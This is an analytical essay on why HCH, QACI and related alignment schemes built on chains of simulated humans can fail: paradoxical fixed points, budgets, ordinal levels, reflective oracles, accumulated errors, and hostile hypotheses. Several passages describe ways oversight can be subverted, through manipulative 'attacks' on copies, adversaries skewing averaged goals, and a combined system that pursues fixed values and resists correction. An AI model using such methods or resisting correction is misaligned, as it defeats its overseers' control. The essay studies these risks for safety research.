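The CALL rule can't produce a contrarian on its own. If H only hands questions over, the equations always have a solution, because every question on a chain that never ends can take the same arbitrary value. A definition can have no solution only when some copy processes the answer it gets back instead of returning it unchanged. Both HCH and the formulas in the 2023 version of QACI allow copies to do this.

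Forbidding H to repeat a question wouldn't help. A passer, who hands every question to the next copy, can add the date to each message and so never repeat a question, but still never finishes. If a contrarian, who gives the opposite of the next copy's answer, adds the date, two sequences of answers are consistent: 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first copy's answer could therefore be either 0 or 1.

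A chain of deliberators can also have no consistent solution even if no copy appears twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes an infinite list of sentences, due to the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which each sentence says that all the later ones are untrue. The equivalent for an infinite chain of deliberators is a rule that each copy returns 1 if every later copy returns 0, and otherwise returns 0. If the first copy returns 1, all the later ones return 0, but then the second should have returned 1 because every copy after it returns 0. If the first copy returns 0, some later copy returns 1, and the same argument applies to that copy. Philosophers still dispute whether Yablo's list avoids self-reference.

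### How HCH reaches the bottom

A reader of Christiano's post on HCH couldn't see how the calls would ever stop. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same. If he doesn't ask, the machine is never used. The reader also asked why a copy far down would answer alone when the copy just above him did not.

Another commenter answered that identical copies can work on different questions. Hugh answers the questions he can and splits up the rest, as in the example of the lemmas. He can also pass along a count of how often the question has been divided, or the whole list of questions that led to it. Suppose question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A copy working on C who has the list can see that someone is already waiting for an answer to A, and can report that he is stuck instead of asking again.

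The first reader accepted this provided that each sub-question was smaller than the last in some well-ordered sense. But it isn't clear what size would mean for a question about values. "What should the utility function be?" might lead to "What makes a life go well?", then to "Which of a person's wishes count?", and then to "What should we want?" None of these is obviously smaller than the one before, and the last is close to the question Hugh started with.

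### The universal answer

If the questions don't get smaller, some of HCH's fixed points could be strange. One commenter imagined a "universal answer", Z, that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Suppose Hugh always consults the machine before writing. If the machine replies Z to everything, Hugh reads Z and writes Z, so the machine has imitated him perfectly, as the definition requires.

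The same commenter gave a milder example, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate a proof. Hugh asks the machine, learns that he would believe this after consulting it, and defers. Each copy correctly reports what he would say after hearing from the others, even though none of them has any evidence.

Christiano agreed that if the queries aren't well-founded, HCH has a class of solutions even once Hugh is specified. He thought that if one of them is bad, people would have to do some work to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method automatically finding the right one.

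In a tree with ten levels, the copies on the bottom level have nobody to ask, so the universal answer Z can appear only if someone in the tree composes it. Iterated amplification also builds up from what a person can do with little or no help. But an algorithm that searched for any machine consistent with Hugh's behavior would have no basis for choosing the ordinary solution over Z.

### Tarski's theorem and QACI

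Cleo Nardo, the commenter who had questioned Leake about utility functions, argued that QACI's language of answers can't do what Leake wants. The argument relies on a theorem the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s.

Tarski expected a definition of truth to satisfy a simple condition for every sentence, such as

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Suppose a language can describe its own sentences and define truth for all of them. Logicians could then use diagonalization, which applies a sentence pattern to a description of itself, to construct a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true." L would be true if and only if it was not true. So, in ordinary logic, a language that can describe its own sentences can't define its own truth. Defining it requires a stronger language.

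In QACI, evaluation takes the place of truth. H writes a formula, and the definition needs a function that gives each formula its meaning. Nardo pointed out that the language of the formulas must be strictly weaker than the language that defines this function. In practical terms, no formula that H writes can mean QACI itself. To see why, suppose H always answers the question *q* in the universe α with

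1 − QACI(α, *q*).

QACI finds the formula H writes and evaluates it, so QACI(α, *q*) = 1 − QACI(α, *q*). This is the contrarian again.

Nardo's version of QACI lets answers be random, so an even chance of 0 and 1 satisfies this formula if it means "draw an answer from QACI and return the opposite". But H could also write "return 0 if QACI gives 1 with a probability above 1/2, and otherwise return 1." No probability satisfies this second formula, because it makes any probability above 1/2 equal to 0 and any other probability equal to 1.

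Earlier in the same exchange, Leake had told Nardo that H's formula could call for another query. The objection is that no language lets H say this without restriction. Leake and Persson don't settle this in their formalization, because they assume a function that interprets text as mathematics "in some formal language" without specifying which one.

Their definition does avoid part of the problem, though. What they call QACI returns the text that H would write but does not evaluate it. The text H writes in a given universe depends on H's brain and computer, not on what the text means, so a formula can refer to it safely. The definition becomes circular only when H's formula also evaluates the next copy's text in the same language. The 2022 arrangement avoids this by evaluating only the last file, which could be in a simple language that cannot call QACI.

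Going back to that arrangement would answer the objection, but H would lose some of the freedom it has in the 2023 version. Copies could still write each other plans in English, but they couldn't specify an arbitrary new structure of calls to be evaluated mathematically.

### Limiting the number of calls

A budget is the most obvious repair. Let *n* be the number of calls that remain. A final answer still ends the process. If H replies CALL *q′* and *n* is above zero, then

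Resultₙ(*q*) = Resultₙ₋₁(*q′*).

The definition itself tracks the count, so no copy can transcribe it incorrectly. Every chain of calls now ends, and 1 − QACI(α, *q*) is harmless because the inner QACI has a smaller budget than the outer one.

The budget is less reassuring for the contrarian, whose answer depends on whether the number of calls is odd or even. Suppose a copy with no calls left returns 1. With a budget of one call the result is 0, with two it is 1, and with three it is 0 again. A budget of 1,000,000 builds the sea wall and a budget of 1,000,001 doesn't, so whoever sets the budget chooses the answer. With the passer and a budget of 1,000,000, a million copies pass the question along, and the last copy has a day to decide.

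If the copies can see how many days remain, they can spend the final hundred finishing the work. If they can't, the last copy will probably ask for another day as usual, so the definition needs a rule for what happens when that request can't be granted.

Someone also has to set the limit on calls. The developers know the least about how long the work will take, and the first copy of H knows only slightly more. If later copies may raise the limit, endless deferral returns, because a copy who would have asked for another day can ask for another million calls instead.

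The 2022 version of QACI allows a budget large enough that it would never cut off a chain that was going to end, provided H's reply depends only on the file. The file holds 8 billion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000 possible files, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. A chain with more steps than there are possible files must repeat a file and then loop forever. A budget of that many steps would be absurd on a real computer, but nobody has to run the definition. The designers would then only have to decide what a loop should count as.

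If H's replies are partly random, a chain can reach the same file twice and still end. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the work is done. The chance that a chain is still going after 10,000 copies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. An endless chain is possible in principle but has probability zero.

### Levels numbered by ordinals

Nardo thought the most elegant repair was probably transfinite induction, which would give one QACI for each ordinal, or level. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and onward. A formula at one level may call QACI only at lower levels, so "1 minus the answer at level 5" belongs to level 6 or above and has an ordinary value there.

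Ordinals are useful here because every descending sequence of them ends after finitely many steps, even if nobody knows in advance how many. A copy at level ω has to name a finite level for the next copy, perhaps a billion, and the levels go down from there. If H starts at ω·2, the first copy can assign the next one level ω + 1,000. A thousand days later, a copy reaches ω and names the finite level, with a much better idea by then of how much work is left.

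This improves on a fixed budget, but somebody still has to choose the top level, and no copy can call another with as much freedom as it has. The contrarian also needs a new instruction at ω, because there is no level just below it. If the copy there calls level 1,000,000, the result may be the opposite of what level 1,000,001 would have given.

The levels are also hard to write down. *Kripke's outline of a theory of truth*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, objects that ordinals are set-theoretic objects, which people can't simply plug into a formula they are meant to use. H would have to use written names for ordinals and know that each name really stands for one. If a name doesn't, the levels below it may go down forever.

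*Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) describes the resulting limit for theories of truth. Before trusting the theory at some level, people would need a proof that its index is an ordinal, and any given theory can prove this only for ordinals up to a certain point. Moving up the hierarchy should make larger ordinals provable, although according to the paper this works more subtly than one might expect. H would probably never need levels that high. A thousand uses of ω are easy to write down and justify, and they allow a budget that copies can revise a thousand times.

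### Leaving some answers without a value

A different approach keeps one language but allows some formulas to have no value. In logic, this approach goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975). Applied to H's answers, Kripke's construction starts with no values. It first evaluates the formulas that contain no calls, then those whose calls now have values. It repeats this second step, through infinitely many stages if necessary, until a further stage adds no new values.

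The counter's answer appears after a few stages. The contrarian's never appears, and neither does the passer's, which would need to have a value already before it could get one. Kripke called a sentence grounded if it gets its value this way, in the minimal fixed point. Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Notes to Liar Paradox* that there are many other fixed points, and that a sentence can have a value in one of them without being grounded. The passer is an example, since someone could assign it either 0 or 1 afterwards without causing a contradiction. Choosing the minimal fixed point therefore also excludes the universal answer, unless some copy writes it without relying on another copy that already has.

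If H's formula is "return 1 if every one of these infinitely many copies approves", and each copy's answer is grounded, Kripke's construction gives the formula a value too, even though a program that checked the copies one by one might never finish. The construction gives no value to the sentences in Yablo's list. According to Wintein (2011), in *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate*, it gives both these sentences and the liar sentence a third status, ungrounded.

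This seems to suit QACI, where evaluation may already return nothing and the definition discards failed answers. Nardo's formula would be one more failure. Ordinary programming languages work similarly. A Python program can run any Python program, including itself, and a contrarian written in Python never finishes.

Allowing answers to have no value doesn't prevent contradictions if H's formulas can detect when an answer has no value. For example, a rule could return 1 if the next copy's answer has no value, and otherwise return the opposite of that answer. If every copy uses this rule on the same question, an answer with no value becomes 1, an answer of 1 becomes 0, and an answer of 0 becomes 1, so none of the three is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the sentence "This sentence is not true", which remains paradoxical even if one accepts that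 some sentences are neither true nor false, because "not true" covers those as well.

QACI relies on detecting broken answers when H writes a rule that sends them to a new copy for repair. Kripke's approach would force H to limit such rules. H could safely check for a missing bracket, because a program can do that without evaluating the formula, but checking whether an answer depends on itself forever isn't safe in general. Wintein specifies circumstances in which a language can contain a predicate for its own ungrounded sentences, so some checks for endless self-dependence may be possible, but H couldn't use them freely.

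### Randomized answers

If a probability of 1/2 satisfies the contrarian, perhaps the definition should allow probabilities everywhere. Logicians have tried something similar with truth values between 0 and 1. The liar and every sentence on Yablo's list get 1/2. *Infinitesimally False* defends a theory of this kind, based on Łukasiewicz logic, against Greg Restall's proof that a version with quantifiers ("all" and "some") is ω-inconsistent. This means roughly that that version can prove a property for each number separately and also prove that some number lacks it.

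*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies how programs could predict other programs that are predicting them. It defines an oracle O that answers questions of the form "Does the program M return 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", where M may itself consult O. The oracle must answer yes (1) if the true probability is above *p* and no (0) if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

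Their version of the contrarian is the program M = 1 − O(M, 1/2), which queries the oracle on whether M is more likely to return 1 than 0, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, M returns 0, and if it always answers no, M returns 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) works through the same example and concludes that every valid reflective oracle must answer this query with 1/2.

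Such an oracle exists for all programs at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves this using a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A graph of how often M returns 1 against the oracle's predicted frequency illustrates the idea. The line stays at 1 until the middle, then drops to 0, and never meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. Allowing randomization at 1/2 fills in the drop with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal.

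The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution, though. If M returns O(M, 1/2), it does whatever the oracle predicts, so the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues similarly proved that agents who use a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, and that every equilibrium of a game results from some oracle. If two copies of H each want to recommend whatever the other recommends, they both recommend building the wall under one oracle and leaving the harbor alone under another.

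The oracle has even more freedom when a program might never finish. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), the oracle completes M by dividing the missing 0.2 between the two answers, so the final probability of a 1 can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. For a passer who never returns anything, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The definition then has a value, but that value comes from the oracle and gives the AI no information about what H wants.

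The designers could make the value unique by naming one oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed how to construct one that is limit computable, meaning that a program can keep improving its guesses about the oracle's answers but can't tell how close it is. The program lists all possible queries in some order and searches through partial oracles that answer more and more of them. A different order or starting point could lead to a different oracle, so a programmer's arbitrary choice might decide between two futures.

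H would also be less able to write formulas that depend on whether a conjecture is true. H's formulas would have to be programs that consult the oracle, and such programs can't express everything that mathematics can. Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use a reflective oracle to determine, in general, whether other programs stop.

### A default when nothing comes back

The definition could also set a default result for every case in which the calls never end. This would have protected Christiano's 2012 proposal from programs that never halt.

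The default has to sit outside the part of the definition that H can call. Suppose the default is 0 and a contrarian could receive it as a reply. Because the calls never end, the next copy's result is 0, so the contrarian returns 1. But the copy then returns a value by the same reasoning, so the default should never have applied.

The choice of default matters whenever the AI doubts that H will finish. A default that scores every action equally has the least effect on the AI's choices. If H would give a forest 0.9 and a parking lot 0.5, adding the same default to both doesn't change which is better, even if the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that the calls end. But if the calls certainly don't end, the AI has no preference between actions.

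More cautious designers might choose a default that gives 1 to shutting down and 0 to everything else. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that H will finish and would then give the forest 0.9 and shutting down 0.3. The forest averages 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and shutting down averages 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, so the AI shuts down. That may be what the designers want, but the AI does it even though H would probably have finished and preferred the forest. A default of this kind makes the designers' own preferences part of the goal, and gives them more weight the less likely the AI thinks H is to reach a conclusion.

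### Results that never settle

Even if every call ends, the successive results may never converge. In HRH, for example, suppose that in odd rounds the participants give the forest 1 and a new city 0. In even rounds they read the previous round's arguments, find them one-sided, and reverse the scores. Each round finishes on time and returns a clear utility function, but the sequence of functions has no limit. The ELK chain faces the same difficulty, because its H_limit exists only if the successive delegates eventually want similar things.

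Stopping at a fixed round brings back the problem with the budget, since the city wins in round 1,000 and the forest in round 1,001. Averaging over the rounds seems fairer. The forest and the city each average 1/2, so a town with large parks that scores 0.7 in every round beats both. People who keep changing their minds between the two extremes might well accept that result.

But a long-run average doesn't always exist. Suppose the participants hold each view for twice as long as the one before, favoring the forest for one round, the city for two, the forest for four, the city for eight, and so on. The forest's average falls to 1/3 by the end of each city period and climbs back to about 2/3 by the end of each forest period, so it never settles. This pattern is plausible because each reversal might take longer as the arguments for the current view pile up.

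A process that changes gradually may settle where one that jumps would not. Suppose a contrarian's probability p of answering 1 starts at 1, and each round moves it only a tenth of the way toward 1 − p. The probability falls to 0.9, then 0.82, then 0.756, and approaches 1/2. Iterated amplification, where the model learns continuously from its own assisted answers, might behave more like this than like sudden reversals. The model would then have stable probabilities, but a person who asked it about the harbor would still get each of two opposite recommendations about half the time.

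## Whether errors build up over many calls

A chain of calls can end on time, with a valid formula, and still give a bad result. Suppose each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in a way that no later copy can repair. The chance that 10,000 calls in a row all go right is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A thousand years of one-day queries takes 365,000 calls, and the chance that all of those go right is about 1 in 7 quadrillion.

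Engineers usually deal with this by repeating the work. If three independent copies do each day's task and the chain continues with the majority's answer, a step fails only when at least two copies fail. That happens about 3 times in 100 million. A chain of 10,000 steps then succeeds about 99.97% of the time, and a chain of 365,000 steps about 98.9%.

Whether errors build up depends a lot on whether later copies can fix them. If each later copy has a 1 in 100 chance of noticing and fixing an error, the work is in a bad state only about 1% of the time, however long the chain runs. But the dangerous errors are the ones that H can't see, and another copy of H is unlikely to see them either.

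### Copies that fail together

The 99.97% figure assumes that the three copies make unrelated mistakes, but they are the same person reading the same file. If H misreads an ambiguous sentence because of a lifelong habit, all three copies will misread it. Suppose one error in ten has a shared cause like this. Each step then has a 1 in 100,000 chance that all the copies fail at once. The chance of getting through 10,000 steps falls to about 90%, and using a hundred copies per step would not raise it.

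Christiano discussed this problem in *Universality and Security Amplification*, which imagines many copies of him working together. He supposed that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group can cope with that, because two members are unlikely to have the urge on the same day. But a clever argument might convince him to sabotage the group, and if ten copies saw the argument, it would convince all ten. He called a message or series of messages with this effect an attack.

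His remedy was to divide questions until each part is too simple to contain an attack. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu, so a copy who receives only that part sees little of the original. To measure simplicity, he imagined a well-meaning person picking questions at random. If μ(*Q*) is the chance of picking *Q*, its complexity is

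k(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*).

The plan works if the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs. Christiano thought people could test 100 million random questions on a careful person, and he would be surprised if one were an attack, but he would feel unsafe relying on 10³⁰. He was also sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one.

Dividing questions this finely makes some answers worse. A group translating a French sentence that no member may read in full will translate it badly, and after enough division it might only be able to recommend a dictionary. The remedy also doesn't suit a hand-over chain like QACI, where each copy opens a file that may hold years of work, so an argument that misled one copy can mislead the next.

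A group of copies can go wrong even if no single copy makes a mistake. In Christiano's example, one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behavior is best according to that answer. Both steps look harmless, but together they can produce a system that pursues a fixed description of the user's values and resists correction. The task these proposals give H is worryingly similar to the one in this example.

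Majority voting also works only when separate copies can give the same answer, as they should when adding the same numbers but will not when drafting a utility function. Christiano suggested letting the copies talk, propose answers and vote on the proposals. He noticed that if they choose one copy's plan, the others may be unable to continue it because they don't share the thinking behind it. The copies therefore have to develop a plan together, which leaves less time for the task itself.

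### What a caller can catch

In a chain, a copy gets the draft and the reasons for believing it from the same notes. If yesterday's copy misunderstood the assignment, today's copy will probably read a clear explanation of the mistaken version. Under the basic rule, H writes the entire next question. The designers could help by having the definition put the original question at the top of every file, where no copy can reword it.

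More explanation can sometimes hurt. The discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay* mentions a study in which people could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they stopped experimenting too early. Similarly, a copy of H who explains a draft well might discourage the next copy from looking for an alternative.

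In a tree, the caller remembers what they wanted and can reject a bad reply. To see how much this helps, suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making its own mistake, reads ten replies, and fails to notice a fraction *m* of the bad ones. The chance of a bad answer from a tree with *n* levels is then roughly

fₙ = 1/10,000 + 10 × *m* × fₙ₋₁.

If callers miss one bad reply in a hundred, fₙ, the chance of a bad answer, stays near 1 in 9,000 however many levels there are. If they miss one in five, the chance roughly doubles with each level, and a ten-level tree gives a bad answer about 10% of the time. The chance levels off only if callers miss fewer than one bad reply in ten, because each caller reads ten replies.

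A tree can contain over a billion calls, of which more than 100,000 go wrong, and still give a good answer, but only if callers recognize the bad replies. The most persuasive bad replies, such as the universal answer, are the hardest to recognize. Asking a fresh copy the same question may produce the same mistake, so a suspicious caller has to change the question.

### The comparison with ordinary life

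In the ELK proposal, Christiano and colleagues responded to the worry about drift by arguing that daily life already carries the same risk. They compared the process to a "bucket brigade", in which each day's self passes decisions on to the next. They also argued that future people can build better tools and grow over many generations. If people with those advantages can't work out what to do, they saw no real hope of a solution.

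This is a good reply for the ELK chain, whose members mostly live in the real world. It is weaker for a simulated chain, because the simulation may lack the checks of ordinary life. Someone who reaches a strange conclusion after a week of thinking alone has friends who remember what they used to think. A builder with a wrong theory of concrete finds out when the wall cracks. Mistakes about values are harder to expose, but a person who decides that solitude is the best life can test that belief by living alone for a month.

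In QACI, H can argue with copies, but they share H's blind spots. H can also consult records of the world, but can't try a policy on the real harbor town and see how people respond. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, H could simulate other people as critics, but would have to choose them and set the conditions they live in.

One advantage of fresh copies is that only the notes can drift. This would be reassuring if something outside the chain regularly corrected the notes.

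Ordinary life also gives little evidence about very long chains. Someone who lives to 80 passes decisions to the next day's self about 29,000 times, less than a tenth of the 365,000 calls in a thousand-year chain. Civilizations have lasted longer, but their members have different weaknesses, and the young can ignore what their elders decided.

Mistakes in a chain could also do more damage than most people's mistakes, because the last member of the chain sets the goal of a powerful AI. A commenter on the relay experiment doubted that their self of five years earlier would have been safe to make vastly more powerful, even judged by their own values.

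### Manipulation that looks like chance

Drift is harder to control if someone causes it deliberately, like the marketer in the earlier example whose advertisement eventually turns a viewer into a paperclip enthusiast. Asking the AI narrow questions doesn't help, because a clever plan that works for reasons H can't understand looks the same to H as random noise.

Christiano and colleagues therefore relied on the manipulation being rare unless someone carefully selects for it, rather than trying to detect it. Before seeing any advertisement, H might have a thousand to choose from and no preference among them. Each leads to a different future self, and all of these future selves look equally trustworthy to H at that point.

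Suppose 999 of those people would give a world full of paperclips a score of 0.05, and the one who saw the marketer's advertisement would give it 1. The paperclip plan gets a perfect score if the AI asks only that last person, but 0.051 if it averages over all thousand. H doesn't need to know which advertisement was dangerous or how it worked.

For this to work, the AI has to consider what the marketer could have done differently, as well as its own possible actions, which it can't do if it has no idea that the marketer exists. Christiano and colleagues hoped that an AI that understands only in general terms that someone may be trying to influence H could estimate, in equally general terms, what H would otherwise have concluded. They considered this plausible but far from certain.

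They also gave a counterexample to their own method. Suppose people stay sane in ordinary air but go mad in most other mixtures of gases, too slowly for an observer to notice. The AI imagines a hundred mixtures, and people go mad in 99 of them. H knows nothing about gases, so all hundred futures look equally acceptable. The sane person is now the exception, just as the paperclip enthusiast was, and the average mostly reflects the conclusions of the mad.

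Averaging could suppress a rare insight in the same way. If only one book in a thousand would lead H to realize that a common practice was cruel, its reader would be outvoted by 999 people who never thought about the practice.

Christiano and colleagues responded by treating the average as a presumption that a good argument can override. "This is the air people are used to" is a good argument, but "this is what would have happened anyway" is not, because a manipulator may have arranged what would have happened. The AI should also keep people in familiar conditions where it can, or change those conditions slowly. This seems sensible, but someone has to judge which conditions matter, and H may never have thought about some of them, such as air.

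The same advice favors QACI's short queries over the 2012 simulation, since a day at a computer is closer to ordinary human experience than a thousand years in a virtual house.

### Averaging or choosing at random

QACI also uses an average, but over hypotheses about the universe and H instead of H's possible futures. Nardo preferred to pick one hypothesis at random and keep it. If hostile answers have 5% of the weight, this gives a 95% chance of avoiding them, whereas in an average they jointly influence every decision. Nardo considered 5% a conservative estimate, partly because hostile agents might influence the simple hypotheses that such methods favor, and partly because a long chain might not preserve H's good intentions.

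How much could the 5% achieve? Leake and Persson restrict scores to between 0 and 1, which limits it. Suppose the benign hypotheses give plan A 0.90 and plan B 0.87, while the hostile ones give A 0 and B 1. A averages 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and B averages 0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.8765, so B wins. If the benign hypotheses had given B only 0.80, it would have averaged 0.81 and lost. A coalition with weight *w* can reverse a difference of at most

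*w* / (1 − *w*),

which is about 0.053 when *w* is 5%.

By the benign hypotheses' own scores, averaging loses at most about 0.053, while random choice has a 5% chance of losing everything. H could further reduce the risk from averaging by scoring every unacceptable plan 0 and every acceptable one at least 0.5. If the benign copies all did this and agreed on which plans were acceptable, the coalition could influence only which acceptable plan won.

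But this calculation depends on the benign copies' scores being accurate. Among a billion possible commands, there may be a disastrous one that benign copies mistakenly rate almost as highly as the best, and the coalition would need only a little influence to get it selected. Nardo suspected that random choice was safer but wasn't sure.

Which method is better also depends on the coalition's weight. Under averaging, a coalition with 30% of the weight could reverse a difference of 0.43, and one with more than 50% could decide any outcome. Random choice would still leave a 40% chance of following a benign hypothesis if the coalition had 60%. Averaging therefore looks better if hostile hypotheses are rare, and random choice if they are common.

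Random choice also has a drawback when nobody is hostile. In the earlier gene-edited mosquito example, an AI that followed one random model of H would release the insect everywhere 40% of the time, whereas an AI that averaged over the models would run the test first.

Rose bargaining, the possible replacement for the simple average, addresses a weakness of some other bargaining rules, which reward a party for inventing worse things to do to the others. Suppose a hostile party could take an action that would gain it 10 and harm everyone else by 100. Under Rose, the others give it about 10 to prevent the action, and would give no more if the harm were ten times worse. If the action would gain the hostile party nothing, they give it nothing.

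This would limit extortion without removing the coalition's influence. Threats would still work in proportion to what the party making them would gain. In QACI, the bargaining rule uses only scores, so it treats a hostile author who wants a terrible world the same as one who gives that world a score of 1 to extract concessions. A simple average needs this protection less because nobody negotiates, so threats would matter only if benign copies changed their own scores in response. Rose is therefore most useful if the designers expect threats, and does less to address Nardo's original worry that malign answers would have any weight.

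### Whether to make one more call

Each copy of H has to decide whether to finish the work or hand it over. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, studied when a person should let an agent decide. They considered how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and the range of decisions it would face. They assumed that both the person and the agent maximize expected utility.

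When the two share the same values, a 2021 theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the condition for handing over every possible decision. The principal must totally trust the agent, which means that for any quantity *X* and any number *t*,

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

Here E is the principal's own expectation. Suppose today's H learns that tomorrow's H will expect draft B to score at least 0.9. If today's H would then expect the same, the condition holds for that draft. Now suppose today's H learns that tomorrow's H will expect a world full of paperclips to score at least 0.9. Today's H would probably suspect that this change of mind came from a manipulative advertisement rather than a discovery, and would still expect a low score. An H who takes manipulation seriously therefore can't totally trust every possible successor.

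Herrmann and colleagues proved that when a principal's and an agent's values may differ, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. After learning the agent's beliefs and values, the principal must agree with how the agent ranks actions. A fresh copy of H might meet this condition, at least before opening the file, but it is harder to meet for a successor who has lived another ten years.

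A single decision is less demanding. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it, and gets 2 on average. Her agent Bob learns one value that isn't in the box, which helps him decide whether to open it. But whenever he opens it, his own payoff is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers.

If Bob shared her values, she would get about 2.33 on average by letting him decide. With his actual values, she gets about 1.92. His knowledge raises her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

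In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can reach more boxes. Her three boxes are worth 0.67 on average and his five are worth 1.9, so she should delegate even if he charges a fee of 1. The next copy of H has a similar advantage, because it has another day to work and can make further calls.

What H hands over matters a great deal. Checking a draft against twenty cases is a limited task, so a somewhat unreliable successor could still be worth asking. Asking a successor to decide what the utility function should be is much closer to handing over every decision, because the AI will use that function for everything it does. H also can't learn from experience which successors to trust, because H never sees the results.

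Herrmann and colleagues left sequences of decisions for later work, but the original arithmetic shows why a sequence needs attention. Suppose a draft's value *v* runs from 0 to 1, and each new call removes a thousandth of the remaining gap between *v* and 1. Each call also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the draft permanently, which reduces its value to 0. Another call is worth making only while

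(1 − *v*) / 1,000 > *v* / 10,000.

The two sides are equal when *v* is 10/11, or about 0.91. Starting from zero, the chain reaches that value after about 2,400 calls, with a 79% chance that nothing has gone permanently wrong. After 10,000 calls, a surviving draft would be almost perfect, but only 37% of chains would have one. H should therefore stop after about six and a half years, even though each further day of successful work would improve the draft.
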